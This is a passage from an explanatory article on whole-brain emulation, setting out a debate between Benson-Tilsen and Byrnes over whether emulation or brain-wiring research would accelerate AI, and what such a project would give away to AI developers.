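| 5 to 10 hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Just about plausible |
| A month | Growth and loss of synapses as well | Probably long enough |

Builders could get the same work from short-lived copies in less running time by saving a copy partway through. Suppose a copy lasts ten hours and spends eight of them reading about a problem, which leaves two for new work. A hundred copies would take 1,000 hours of running time to do 200 hours of new work. If the builders ran one copy for eight hours, saved it and started all hundred from that point, they would need only 208 hours.

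But this trick works only if the copy can remember what it read for eight hours, so the builders would have to model lasting changes in its synapses. The longer a copy has to last, the more its builders must find out about how brains learn, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't want AI developers to have that knowledge. The builders can reveal less of it by making the copy less useful, but it's hard to see how they could get a useful scientist this way without revealing some.

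A frozen copy would still reveal how to scan a brain and model its fast activity, and an AI developer could add their own learning rule.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the wiring

Byrnes agreed with the essay's main point. If he knew only that somebody planned to do emulation research, he would guess that the work was harmful, though he wouldn't be very sure. But he objected to judging research by its label, and wanted to know what a particular project would find and what people could do with it.

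His example was a map of a whole brain's wiring, which he thinks would do more good than harm. His reasons depend on his view of how the brain is organised. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from the animal's experience, a bit like an artificial neural network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives that determine what the animal wants.

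AI developers would mostly be interested in the learning subsystem, and Byrnes doesn't think a wiring map would tell them much about it. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. Byrnes thinks the cortex does much the same thing everywhere, so he expects small studies have already measured almost anything a huge map could show about one patch of it. A map also records the brain at only one moment, so it might show what an animal has learned but little about how it learned it. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so Byrnes worries more about how brains work out something new.

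Byrnes thinks the map would reveal much more about the steering subsystem, which he describes as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons with different jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that researchers figure out about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show which groups to study first, though not which ones make people compassionate. Byrnes hopes that knowing how human kindness works would help people build kind AI. He fears that developers will otherwise copy the cortex's learning algorithm first and then have no idea how to make the result care about anyone.

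Benson-Tilsen was less sure about connectomics than about emulation as a whole. He accepted that a wiring map alone wouldn't produce an emulation, and that the existing map of mouse cortex is some reason to think another map would add little. But the human cortex might contain something new, and emulating a whole brain would require scanning the cortex too. He also doubted that knowledge of human drives would help much with AI safety.

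They disagreed most about how to decide under so much uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers who cared about safety have often sped up AI by mistake, and that funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would do so. He compared this to a used car lot, where a buyer who can't tell which cars are good should go elsewhere, even though there may be a good one. Byrnes called this an overreaction. He noted that Benson-Tilsen had co-written a well-known theoretical paper that failed the same test, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that it probably shouldn't have been published. The amount of AI acceleration Byrnes would accept is "high but not infinite".

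They do agree that a project aiming for a full human emulation would probably help AI developers before it succeeded. They also think that a finished emulation could be very useful, that a copy that can't learn poses little danger, and that copying without understanding won't work in practice.

Byrnes's argument is persuasive about wiring maps, but an emulation project would also have to measure the rules by which synapses change, and those rules describe how the brain learns. His argument would better support mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem, which would cost much less than mapping the whole brain. Even then, other people could use the improved scanning methods on the cortex.

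### What a copying project would give away

AI developers could gain from an emulation project in three ways. They could use theory the builders needed before starting, tools and data the builders produced along the way, or discoveries people made by studying the finished emulation.

| What AI developers could use | When it becomes available | Effect of copying with little theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
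| Theory needed to build the emulation | Before the emulation runs | Much less of it |
| Tools, data and partial brain emulations | Throughout the project | Probably more |
| Discoveries from studying the emulation | After it runs | No direct effect |

The copying argument covers only the theory of how brains compute. If it's right, nobody has to work out the brain's algorithms before the first emulation runs, and AI developers won't get them from the project before then. This would be an advantage over a project like the one Byrnes favours, which would have to work out how the brain learns and might publish the answer years before it had an emulation.

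However, builders with less theory would need more measurements. Someone who understood how the cortex learns could write the learning rule directly, but a copyist would have to measure how human synapses change, perhaps in tens of millions of experiments on cultured neurons. Those measurements might be the project's most useful result for an AI developer, who could fit a simple rule to them and try it in a large network without knowing why it worked. The rule would be component knowledge, so step 3 of the copying argument would be false.

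Some people are ready to try such things. Allen Institute's *Developing AI models that learn like a real brain* (2026) describes how research fellow Denis Turcu is using the map of mouse visual cortex to change how machines learn. The Astera Institute's neuroscience programme plans to work closely with the institute's AI team, and expects that principles from the brain "can guide the creation of AI world models". Byrnes is a research fellow at Astera, according to Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*.

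So far, AI developers have taken few ideas from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet got far enough to offer much worth taking. He may be right, but his explanation is hard to test, since it predicts that few ideas will reach AI developers until emulation research is well advanced. Alternatively, developers may always find it easier to invent a learning rule than to extract one from living cells. In that case, even a huge set of measurements might make little difference to them.

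It's also unclear how much people would learn from a finished emulation. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or started building large models of human or mouse brains this year. Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it, and Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated the question in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November. People should learn more from an emulation than from those models, because its inner workings would match the brain's.

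The owners could keep outsiders away from the emulation more easily than they could keep a whole field of research secret for decades. But Benson-Tilsen wants an emulation because it could study itself and become more intelligent. If it succeeded, it would have learned how to improve a brain-like mind, and would then have to keep that knowledge from AI developers too.
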